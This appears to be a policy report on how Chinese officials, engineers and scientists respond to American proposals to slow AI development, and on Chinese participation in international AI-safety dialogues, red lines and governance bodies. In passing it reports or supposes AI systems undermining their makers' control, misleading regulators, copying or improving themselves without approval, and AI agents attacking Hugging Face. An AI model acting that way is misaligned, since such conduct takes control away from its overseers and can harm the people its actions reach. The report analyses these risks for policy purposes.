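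His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said the steps need not come strictly in that order.

Amodei's essay also said that democracies must "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", in a passage quoted by Zilan Qian in ChinaTalk. He argued that they could slow down only by as much as they were ahead, or Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access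 to data centres outside China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

Amodei links the requests because the lead makes the slowdown possible. A reader in Beijing can also see how they fit together by considering a Chinese laboratory that is a year behind. It would lose access to chips and American models, and so fall further back, while American companies settled the safety standards with their allies. If China then accepted the same limit on the pace of development as everyone else, the laboratory would stay behind for good. An American could have proposed this plan solely to protect human survival or solely to contain China, so a Chinese reader can't tell Amodei's motive from the plan alone.

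In an earlier essay, from January 2026, Amodei wanted democracies to be able to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports. In May Anthropic published a policy paper on two scenarios for 2028, which called for locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months and argued that this would also help safety talks with Chinese experts. A Party official who had read both could reasonably conclude that Amodei wanted the lead for more than gaining time.

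### "Fearmongering" and a "Cold War playbook"

Global Times replied on Sunday. Its editorial said the essay might look on the surface like a text about global AI security but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the English version, in which the newspaper accused Amodei of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global AI governance. Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but it came from the editorial.

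The Foreign Ministry was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on Monday that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He objected to how Amodei talked about China and called on all parties to work together. Someone could hold these views and still think that AI might escape human control.

The editorial was right that the essay contains containment provisions, but its claim that the slowdown is a cover for them is weaker. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, so Amodei could have argued for keeping those limits without also asking his own industry to slow down. The American government didn't act like a partner in such a scheme either. On the same Monday, Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. In July, before Amodei's essay, more than 1,300 employees of leading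 AI companies, including Anthropic's competitors, had signed an open letter calling for American rules to slow AI development, according to a New York Times report that Cowhig reproduces.

Some Americans distrust Amodei as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf wants someone outside the industry to police it. His objection has nothing to do with China and gives no reason to doubt the danger.

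In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) again called for more coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the incident channel that Washington and Beijing had set up. He also wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Readers in Beijing who had seen his September essay as a plan for containment would have found no reason here to change their minds.

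### A DeepSeek engineer who fears Anthropic

Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who expected AI to lead either to communism or to rule by a few technology companies, published his post the day after Amodei's first essay. He asked readers to guess which outcome would follow if Anthropic controlled the world's most advanced AI forever. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says such control would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk calls the comparison abhorrent but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair answer to what Amodei has said about the Chinese system.

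Liu argues that anyone who doesn't own the best AI will have to manage with feeble versions. If a laboratory publishes its model for anyone to download, no company can withhold it or charge what it likes. Liu therefore wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap, doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it, and says this is why he has stayed at DeepSeek.

Open models limit what a single company can withhold. They do less to equalize access to computing power, because a person with one graphics card can download the same model as a company with a hundred thousand but can't run it at nearly the same scale. A few firms could still end up with most of the useful work.

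The more serious reply is that open models are easier to misuse. A company that runs its model on its own servers can cut off a customer who asks for help with a weapon. Once it has published the model, it can't take it back, and users can retrain it to stop refusing. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had given out information about biological weapons. He has a commercial interest in that complaint, since DeepSeek gives away models that compete with Anthropic's, but others can test the claim themselves. The case for openness gets weaker as models become more dangerous, because a single malicious user can do more harm. Closed models can be dangerous too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI, which had not published them.

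ChinaTalk found overwhelming support for Liu's post in the comments under it and on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two sites where Chinese technologists gather. Some commenters dismissed Amodei's warnings as stale alarmism, and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist". DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it. The comments don't measure how common the view is among Chinese engineers, but they came from the community in closest contact with American AI researchers, which one might have expected to be the least suspicious.

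According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers distrust the warnings because they can't believe Amodei means what he says. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul in the summer, a ChinaTalk contributor explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years. Amodei believes that democracy is better than autocracy and that AI will bring enormous power, so he wants democracies to have it. The attendee was baffled and asked if that was all. Political analysts in Beijing tend to look for the real motive in company accounts and opinion polls, and some expect to find a coordinated plot against China. Engineers feel aggrieved for a different reason, because they grew up thinking they shared a project with their American colleagues and are now discovering that some of those colleagues see a new Cold War.

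In January 2025, the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that describing AI as a race benefited the companies that did so. Wang now runs AI at Meta, and by November 2026 he was warning that humanity might lose control. A Chinese reader could conclude that he has changed his mind, or that he is using a new message to sell AI.

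### "We can't slow down because China won't"

The most common American reason for carrying on is the mirror image of Liu's reason for staying in what he called a cruel arms race. Thompson sets out the version he often hears:

1. America must slow down before somebody builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. America can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. So America can't slow down.

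The third step has some support. Chinese leaders have rejected a general slowdown, and in a leaked transcript from May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors that he is devoted to building AGI. But China has rejected a plan that came with chip controls. Nobody knows how it would respond to a mutual slowdown without them, because Washington has not offered one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who campaign for a pause want both countries to stop under a treaty.

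The second step is too strong, and Amodei doesn't accept it himself. A country that is ahead can slow down for a while without being overtaken. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and both sides have been improving at the same speed. If the Americans drop to half speed and the Chinese don't slow down, the Chinese catch up after 24 months. The Americans do 12 months' work in that time, so they gain 12 months for safety. At four-fifths speed, they do 48 months' work in the 60 months before the Chinese catch up, and again gain 12 months. However they spread out the slowdown, they can't gain more time than the lead they started with.

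This is why Amodei cares so much about the lead. The extra year or two he hopes for would use up all of the 12 to 24 months that his company wants to lock in. But this calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. An article in Lawfare argues that it does, because rivals quickly copy, distil and reverse-engineer the leader's discoveries, so racing ahead often speeds up the rivals too. If so, Chinese companies would also slow down when the Americans did, and the lead would last longer. *America First*, an online essay, argues that the United States could control the pace of AI development on its own because China is in no position to overtake it.

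Smaller precautions barely reduce the American lead. Astral Codex Ten starts from an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power and estimates that the safety rules people have proposed would cost 1% or 2%. This is a good answer to anyone who opposes testing and audits because of China, but it does little to support a slowdown of a year or two, which is a far larger sacrifice.

Qian objects that no lead will ever feel large enough for America to slow down. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls would put America further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has consistently put Chinese models behind. Yet Americans keep saying that China is catching up, and they point to something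 else when the scores don't support this.

Qian argues that China's often-cited advantages in electricity, engineers and data would not change who leads in AI during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't make up for missing chips. China trains many engineers, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese makes up about 1.1% of the web's content, and Chinese companies seldom share the data they hold on their own platforms. She concludes that the fear of China taking the lead is psychological, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

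She shows that several popular reasons for fear are poor ones. She doesn't show that the United States can safely give up its whole lead by slowing down, and DeepSeek's surprise success in early 2025 is a fair reason to keep some of it. But American officials need to say how much. If they said that they would begin to slow down at a lead of twelve months and keep six, Beijing and American voters could hold them to it. Without a number, they can treat each new Chinese model as a reason to put off slowing down.

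### What the American worry gets right

The American worry rests partly on surveillance that already exists. In his January essay, Amodei cited the monitoring of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and called the Chinese government the one with the clearest path to an AI-enabled "totalitarian nightmare". According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'*, he reasoned that dictatorships have always needed many people to read letters, follow suspects and make arrests, and some of them might refuse. AI could do much of that work, and it could read everything. He wrote that ordinary Chinese people would probably suffer most. He also feared that democratic governments would misuse the same tools, and in passages quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) he named AI companies, somewhat awkwardly, as the next risk after authoritarian states. These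 concerns suggest that containing China was not the essay's only purpose.

Verifying an agreement to slow down AI would be harder than Amodei's critics usually admit. Inspectors can count missile silos, but this agreement would limit a rate of progress. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure where the frontier is. A data centre also looks much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or serving an old one. Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside American companies, but it is hard to imagine DeepSeek giving American evaluators the same access as employees, or OpenAI giving Chinese evaluators that access.

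The United States would also be more likely than China to get caught cheating. Employees like the 1,300 who signed the July letter could expose an American company that cheated, and newspapers would be eager to print what they said. Censorship makes such a leak much less likely in China. So an American can reasonably want stronger proof from China than a Chinese official would need from America. That official might reply that he can't rely on a president who says there will be no brakes.

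A limited version of the military argument is strong. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. A country that kept developing such models in secret could therefore gain an advantage in cyberattacks that its rival might notice only in a crisis. Bauschard (2026), who criticises Amodei at length, concedes in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough military capability to deter an attack.

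The stronger form of the argument is that whoever builds superintelligence first will have a "decisive strategic advantage". According to Thompson's article, Scott Bessent thinks that if China were first, it could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find this very hard to accept, though he thinks the pressure on each side to race is real. Bauschard asks how China would react if America were about to gain such an advantage. If Washington could not tolerate a Chinese lead, Beijing should object to an American one for the same reason, and America's attempt to secure a lead could provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent. He also asks why anyone would expect the United States to stay in control of an AI that powerful.

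### Doubting the man and believing the danger

Several Chinese writers distrust Amodei without dismissing the dangers he warns about. Zhong Yan, writing on the *Qiushi* website in July, blamed America's market-led policy for the Hugging Face attack but still called loss of control a real risk. The senior cybersecurity official who warned of "extreme loss of control" used American accidents as his evidence. Liu, who distrusts Anthropic completely, is also frightened of where AI is heading, but he worries most about who will own it and says little about whether anyone could switch it off.

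Global Times seems to have made the same distinction. It relayed the extinction warning by Anthropic's researchers, then attacked the company's chief executive three days later. He and the researchers had warned of much the same danger, but the researchers had not combined their warning with a call for chip controls. Some of the difference in tone is because the warning appeared in a news report and the attack in an editorial.

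Some people who distrust the speaker also stop believing the warning. The commenters who called Amodei's warnings stale were judging the danger by who described it. That is a mistake, because the Hugging Face attack happened regardless of what he wanted from it. But it is understandable, because few readers can check a claim about machines that don't exist yet, so they judge it by what the speaker has to gain.

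A speaker can reduce that suspicion by offering to give something up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower work, far more than any American lead could cover. He therefore wants the United States to pause its AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Unlike Amodei's plan, this would put American companies' advantage at risk before China had promised anything. If the talks failed and the Party was determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down. Chinese officials can read about this fallback too, which may renew some of their suspicion.

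## How have Chinese researchers taken part in the international debate so far?

The kind of negotiations Lifland wants would be easier if some people on each side already knew each other. A small group of Chinese scientists has been meeting foreign colleagues since 2023 to discuss catastrophic risks from AI, and its members have signed many of the best-known warnings. But a signature can mean that someone helped write a text, debated it for three days, or only filled in an online form.

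### Signatures, and a briefing in New York

In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the *Beijing AI Principles* with leading universities, research institutes and companies. The last of the fifteen principles calls for continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and another calls for international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". Western researchers had agreed on similar language at Asilomar in California two years earlier, but the text shows that leading Chinese institutions were willing to mention superintelligence in a public document well before ChatGPT.

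In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng Yi and Tsinghua's Zhang Ya-Qin signed it. Their signatures made it harder to describe the fear as purely Western, but Americans had written the sentence, and the Chinese signatories could only accept or refuse it.

Zeng had more freedom two months later, when he and Jack Clark of Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council at its first meeting on AI. MIRI quotes him as telling the council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". Diplomats thus heard this from a scientist at a Chinese state academy as well as from an American company. The council made no decision on it.

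Zeng then joined the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. In 2024 it recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments, and the UN has since created both. He was one of about forty members, and many people had already proposed an AI panel like the one on climate change, so he deserves only a small part of the credit.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The Future of Life Institute, the American group that organised the statement, counted almost 65,000 signatures soon after release and listed Peng Zhang, presumably the head of Zhipu, among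 the company executives who signed. The Chinese government has never endorsed such a ban.

### Five dialogues

Chinese scientists have helped draft joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that Yao, Zhang, the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley started in 2023. Participants meet for a few days and sign a statement at the end. They don't represent their governments, so the dialogue is unofficial, or "Track 2".

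The signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include these numbers of people based in China:

| Dialogue | Main demands | Based in China |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines and registration of powerful models | 13 of 24 (54%) |
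| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees from developers and research on verification | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders can verify and systems that are safe by design | 15 of 32 (47%) |

The five red lines are in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

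1. No AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers building new systems of similar or greater ability as well as making exact copies.
2. No AI should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. No AI should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
4. No AI should carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
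5. No AI should be able to consistently mislead its makers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The signatories wanted to require developers to prove that their systems would stay within these limits. Countries would lose access to global markets if their domestic rules failed an international audit. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

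The Venice participants built on this list. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, their text published in Noema, asked developers to show their own national authorities that a system would not cross lines such as those drawn in Beijing. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' control, a danger that earlier statements had mostly placed in the future.

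The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, turned to misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the participants warned that people with very little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They asked countries to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. Tsinghua's account mentions loss of control only as one of the broader challenges ahead. Focusing on misuse may have been sensible, because rival governments may find it easier to cooperate against criminals and terrorists than to limit their own companies.

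The clearest effect of Chinese participation in the series was access to people in power. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from FAR.AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, says the officials responded enthusiastically. In Shanghai, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and others met the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on the Politburo. An all-Western group probably wouldn't have gotten either meeting. The official accounts of Hinton's meetings don't reveal which risks came up.

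### Who signs, and who doesn't

China-based people made up half of the signatories at the two meetings in China (28 of 56) but 30% at the two in Europe (15 of 50), so their share depends a good deal on who has to travel.

The 43 China-based signatures come from only 25 people. Yao is the only one who signed all four statements, and at least six of the 25 hold posts at Tsinghua. People from the AI companies Zhipu, ByteDance, RealAI and StepFun signed at least one statement, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent signed any. On the American side, a researcher from Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but nobody signed as an employee of OpenAI or Google. The series has drawn many professors and relatively few people who run the most advanced laboratories.

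Zhipu is also working on self-improvement, even though its leaders signed such statements. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines, and its founder, Tang Jie, signed in Venice. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* also lists Tang as an initial signatory. Zhipu's 2026 plan for models that train themselves doesn't strictly break the first Beijing red line, which allows self-improvement with human approval and assistance. To comply, the company would have to keep people involved, but Tang calls his goal "complete" self-training.

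*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a major paper published in September, warns that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less, and that people could lose control of the resulting systems (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, but none gives an affiliation in China. This count goes by where people work, not where they were born.

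The organisers must have had plenty of Chinese contacts, since Hinton, Bengio and Dawn Song of Berkeley had all signed IDAIS statements with Chinese colleagues. The subject wasn't new in China either. In July 2025, Zheng Nanning, an academician who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that AI could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control" once it was in charge of its own training, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

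A Chinese co-author might have improved the paper's evidence. Its company figures on automated research come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although MiniMax had published a comparable figure in February. Chan and colleagues also warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which might tempt its rivals to strike first. China is the rival most likely to be alarmed by that warning, but the paper had no Chinese co-author.

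China is better represented in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, through its nominated expert and the senior advisers Yao and Zhang. More than 100 experts worked on the report, according to *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (Liu and Yuan, 2026). Chinese involvement probably makes the report harder for Beijing to dismiss as an American document, though the conclusions might have been the same without it. Researchers like those at Fudan also explain the report to Chinese readers.

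### A counterpart for foreign institutes

Starting in 2023, Britain, the United States and other countries set up national institutes for AI safety. When these institutes wanted to meet a Chinese equivalent, it was unclear whom to invite. Several Chinese institutions resolved this in February 2025 by launching the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the AI summit in Paris.

CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions rather than a new agency. The Carnegie Endowment explains that this structure lets the government avoid choosing a favourite among competing institutions. CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. All three have signed IDAIS statements.

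At first, outsiders could not be sure how far the government backed CnAISDA. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official of China's main planning agency, said publicly that the institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first such confirmation by an official. That month CnAISDA ran the first plenary session on safety at the Shanghai conference, where Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research academy, warned that AI might help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

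The session also produced a revision of the companies' December 2024 safety pledge. A new clause commits signatories to take part in international discussions of AI safety. But it is vaguer elsewhere, because it drops the original references to AI agents and robots and doesn't define the "frontier" risks that companies promise to prevent. Concordia reports that five companies joined the original seventeen. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that some important companies, including DeepSeek, were missing from the second round.

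CnAISDA may already be losing its role as China's main body for AI safety work abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analysis of Chinese technology policy, predicts that a new Chinese-led world organisation will replace it.

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, works on AI risk both internationally and within China. In a speech at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, its chief executive, Brian Tse, asked governments to agree on international red lines. In China, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a framework for managing extreme risks, and the laboratory then tested 18 leading models against it. Concordia also runs a platform that monitors the risks of advanced models, and in August 2026 it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold.

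Foreigners learn much of what they know about Chinese AI safety from Concordia's newsletters and reports, which are also the source of much of this report's information about CnAISDA. Without them, Zheng's warning and Huo's remark might have gone unnoticed abroad. Relying on Concordia calls for some caution, because it has more work if people believe that China takes the danger seriously. Tse also signed the Shanghai statement, which his company then reported on as a sign of growing consensus. Still, its newsletters include unwelcome findings, such as a state-affiliated think tank's view that loss of control should have medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term.

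Some of this work leaves no public trace. In July 2025 Concordia, Tsinghua, Carnegie and two Oxford groups held a workshop on early warnings and crises involving advanced AI. It followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Fourteen months later the Chinese and American governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Even if someone at the workshop gave an official the idea for the channel, outsiders would probably never know.

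### Shanghai and the United Nations

Chinese officials make their own proposals, mostly at the Shanghai conference and the UN. In October 2023 the Foreign Ministry said it supported discussions on an international AI institution within the UN. The next month China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that in September 2024 China offered the UN a project to help developing countries expand their use of AI.

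The conference's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 contains the most specific safety ideas. It proposes that countries recognise one another's safety tests, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. But the conference, not the central government, issued the plan, and Concordia AI points out that no agency was publicly responsible for carrying it out.

The main result came a year later, in July 2026, when 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia but no Western country, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. But Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding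 nations* (2026) notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system, even though China keeps insisting that the UN should be at the centre.

Its main purpose is to help poorer countries catch up. The conference's closing statement, reproduced in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), has fifteen points. Four mainly concern security, including a demand that AI remain under human control. The statement leaves out the scientists' strongest warnings and doesn't mention superintelligence, extinction or self-copying. Many of the foreign delegations probably cared more about chips, data and training places, and might have seen a warning about superintelligence as inessential.

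### Following one red line

The ban on self-copying is a good test of whether expert statements affect government texts, because the idea is specific enough to follow.

- **January 2024.** Premier Li Qiang says at Davos that human control over AI is a red line.
- **March 2024.** The scientists in Beijing declare that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, and present this to officials.
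- **September 2024.** China's first AI Safety Governance Framework includes self-copying in its loss-of-control scenario.
- **July 2025.** The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia publish their risk framework, which covers both self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by machines.
- **September 2025.** The second government framework expands that scenario.
- **September 2026.** The third framework warns about recursive self-improvement.

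The evidence of influence is strongest for the laboratory's framework. Two of the laboratory's researchers signed the Venice statement, and Tse signed in Shanghai just before the framework came out. The framework uses the term "red lines" and also covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and deception, so four of the five Beijing lines have a close counterpart in it. American companies had published similar frameworks by then, so the dialogues were probably not the only source. The framework is voluntary.

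The link to the government's first framework is much weaker. The framework came out six months after the scientists met officials, which is consistent with their having influenced it but doesn't prove that they did. Li had called human control a red line before that meeting, and China's UN ambassador had asked for a stop button in 2023. The details don't match very well either. The regulators included an AI that becomes self-aware, which the scientists hadn't mentioned, and described a danger where the scientists had proposed a ban.

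The scientists and the regulators could also have taken the idea from a common source. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that outside researchers had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and older Western writing had raised the idea too. For this step, then, the record shows only that the two groups agreed.

The other half of the red line, on self-improvement, may trace back to a different person, Zheng Nanning. The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction might go beyond what people can anticipate and control. The framework comes from TC260, the standards committee that drafts such frameworks under the internet regulator. The warning is very close to what Zheng told the Shanghai conference fourteen months earlier. Zheng signed none of the first four IDAIS statements,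 but the Party leadership had already chosen to hear him. If the drafters drew on anyone's words, they may have been his, though the wording is ordinary enough that the committee could have come up with it alone.

Official wording can be much easier to trace from one text to another. The Shanghai conference's closing statement in July 2026 called on leading companies to develop AI prudently and fit guardrails, and said AI agents should have clear limits on their decisions and traceable behaviour. A few days later, Zhong Yan recommended almost exactly these measures on the *Qiushi* website. Nothing in the government frameworks follows the five red lines that closely.

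The general idea has reached as far as Xi himself. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *Forum* identify his July 2026 speech as the first time he is known to have specifically mentioned losing control of AI. They think he may not have meant what foreign safety researchers mean by it, which is a system whose goals conflict with those of its makers.

### Courtesy, diplomacy or conviction

Sceptics suspect that Chinese scientists sign these statements partly out of politeness. Researchers who publish abroad and need foreign partners learn which phrases those partners like. Signing also commits them to almost nothing, since someone could sign a warning in Venice about extinction and still train a larger model at home.

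Participants such as Tse reply that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks, and Yao warns audiences in China about them too. In Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao argues that AI may become hard to control once it is smarter than people, and that the public will benefit only if safety governance works. In the same remarks he promotes Shanghai as a world centre for such governance, so he has more than one reason to welcome these meetings.

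Their assurances can't settle the matter. Politeness could explain a signature on a mild statement, but some of their other actions are much harder to explain that way. Zheng gave his warning at China's flagship AI event, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory spent time and computing power testing models for dangerous abilities, which no foreign guest required.

Others see China's engagement as diplomacy. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) treats the Shanghai conference and WAICO as ways for Beijing to promote its own goals, especially in developing countries. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, accepts that China and the United States will eventually have to cooperate, but he sees little willingness in China "to make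 and abide by robust international commitments on AI safety."

This reading fits WAICO well, and part of CnAISDA's job is openly diplomatic. It does not fit Yao and Zhang's call for a ban on superintelligence, because a diplomat for Beijing would be unlikely to ask for a ban that Beijing has not proposed and that would stop several of China's leading companies. McGuire doubts whether the state would keep a promise, and a scientist's sincerity has little bearing on that. His doubt remains untested because neither government has yet accepted a binding limit on self-improving AI.

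## Could Chinese intellectuals change the global debate on superintelligence?

Chinese scholars could affect the debate in three ways. They could persuade their own leaders that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify a sacrifice, convince Washington that Beijing would make that sacrifice, or supply ideas that people in other countries adopt. Each would take a different kind of person, because a professor whom the Politburo trusts may be unknown in Washington, and a philosopher with readers in California may have no access to the Politburo. The evidence is best for influence on Beijing, although most of it concerns what leaders say rather than what they do.

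### How a professor reaches the Politburo

The academics who advise China's leaders work inside the political system, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). University presidents are generally Party officials, and research priorities follow national goals.

Chinese intellectuals' most visible channel to the leadership is the Politburo's study session, which an anonymous writer describes in ChinaTalk. An academic usually lectures for most of the two hours. Party officials choose the lecturer and work on the text with him. A professor who spoke about historical materialism in 2013 said that the preparation took more than three months, and there can be as many as three dress rehearsals. So a scientist can't use the lecture to surprise Xi with a warning about extinction. The leader mostly uses the sessions to announce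 views he already holds. Scientists have a better chance of influencing those views earlier, through committees and private advice, which outsiders can't observe.

Xi's remarks after Zheng Nanning's lecture at a study session in April 2025 suggest that somebody's advice had reached him. He called the risks of AI "unprecedented" and asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which was more specific than earlier policy statements. Two months before, CnAISDA, the association that represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes, had presented a document in Paris calling for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might threaten human existence. A ChinaTalk article concludes that the thinking of Andrew Yao and Xue Lan had reached the top of the Party. Xue has lectured at three study sessions, most recently in 2019, on emergency management. But Chinese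 officials also talk about early warning and emergency response when they prepare for floods and epidemics, so Xi's staff could have written the sentence without seeing the Paris document. They had probably begun preparing the session before the Paris summit.

Experts clearly used another phrase before Xi did. In 2021 an advisory committee that Xue chaired at the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that asked developers to keep AI always under human control. Xi used nearly the same words in Shanghai five years later, but he may not have meant the same thing or shared the advisers' fear. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Party leaders had for years called for "controllable" AI in contexts that suggested they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology.

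The experts also often raise risks that the officials who invite them do not. Concordia AI found that specialists discussed the risks of the most advanced systems at the World Internet Conference, a state event with close ties to the internet regulator, but the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and left out safety. A law would be better evidence that the experts had persuaded officials than a phrase in a speech. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to NDTV's *Explained*. If the law eventually limits AI systems' ability to copy or improve themselves, the scientists will have achieved much more than they have so far.

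### The climate precedent

In *How China became climate-pilled*, Kyle Chan (2026) argues that Chinese leaders took climate change seriously once they saw it as a threat to China rather than mainly someone else's problem. He thinks the same shift needs to happen with AI safety.

China helped found the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, in 1988. But its leaders worried far more about electricity shortages. In the 1980s and 1990s, peak demand often exceeded supply by 10% to 20%, and parts of the country had rolling blackouts. Chinese negotiators resisted binding limits on emissions, arguing that the industrialised countries had caused most of the problem and should pay more to fix it. Some commentators went further and alleged a "low-carbon conspiracy", claiming that the West was using the climate to hold back China's development. Global Times said something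 very similar about Amodei's plan to slow AI.

Then the government studied the question for itself. Twelve agencies spent four years on the *National Assessment Report on Climate Change*, published in 2006, and found that climate change was already threatening China's ecosystems and food supply, partly through worsening droughts. In 2011 the Five-Year Plan made clean technology a central aim, and public denial of climate change stopped. Chan leaves open whether censors helped to stop it.

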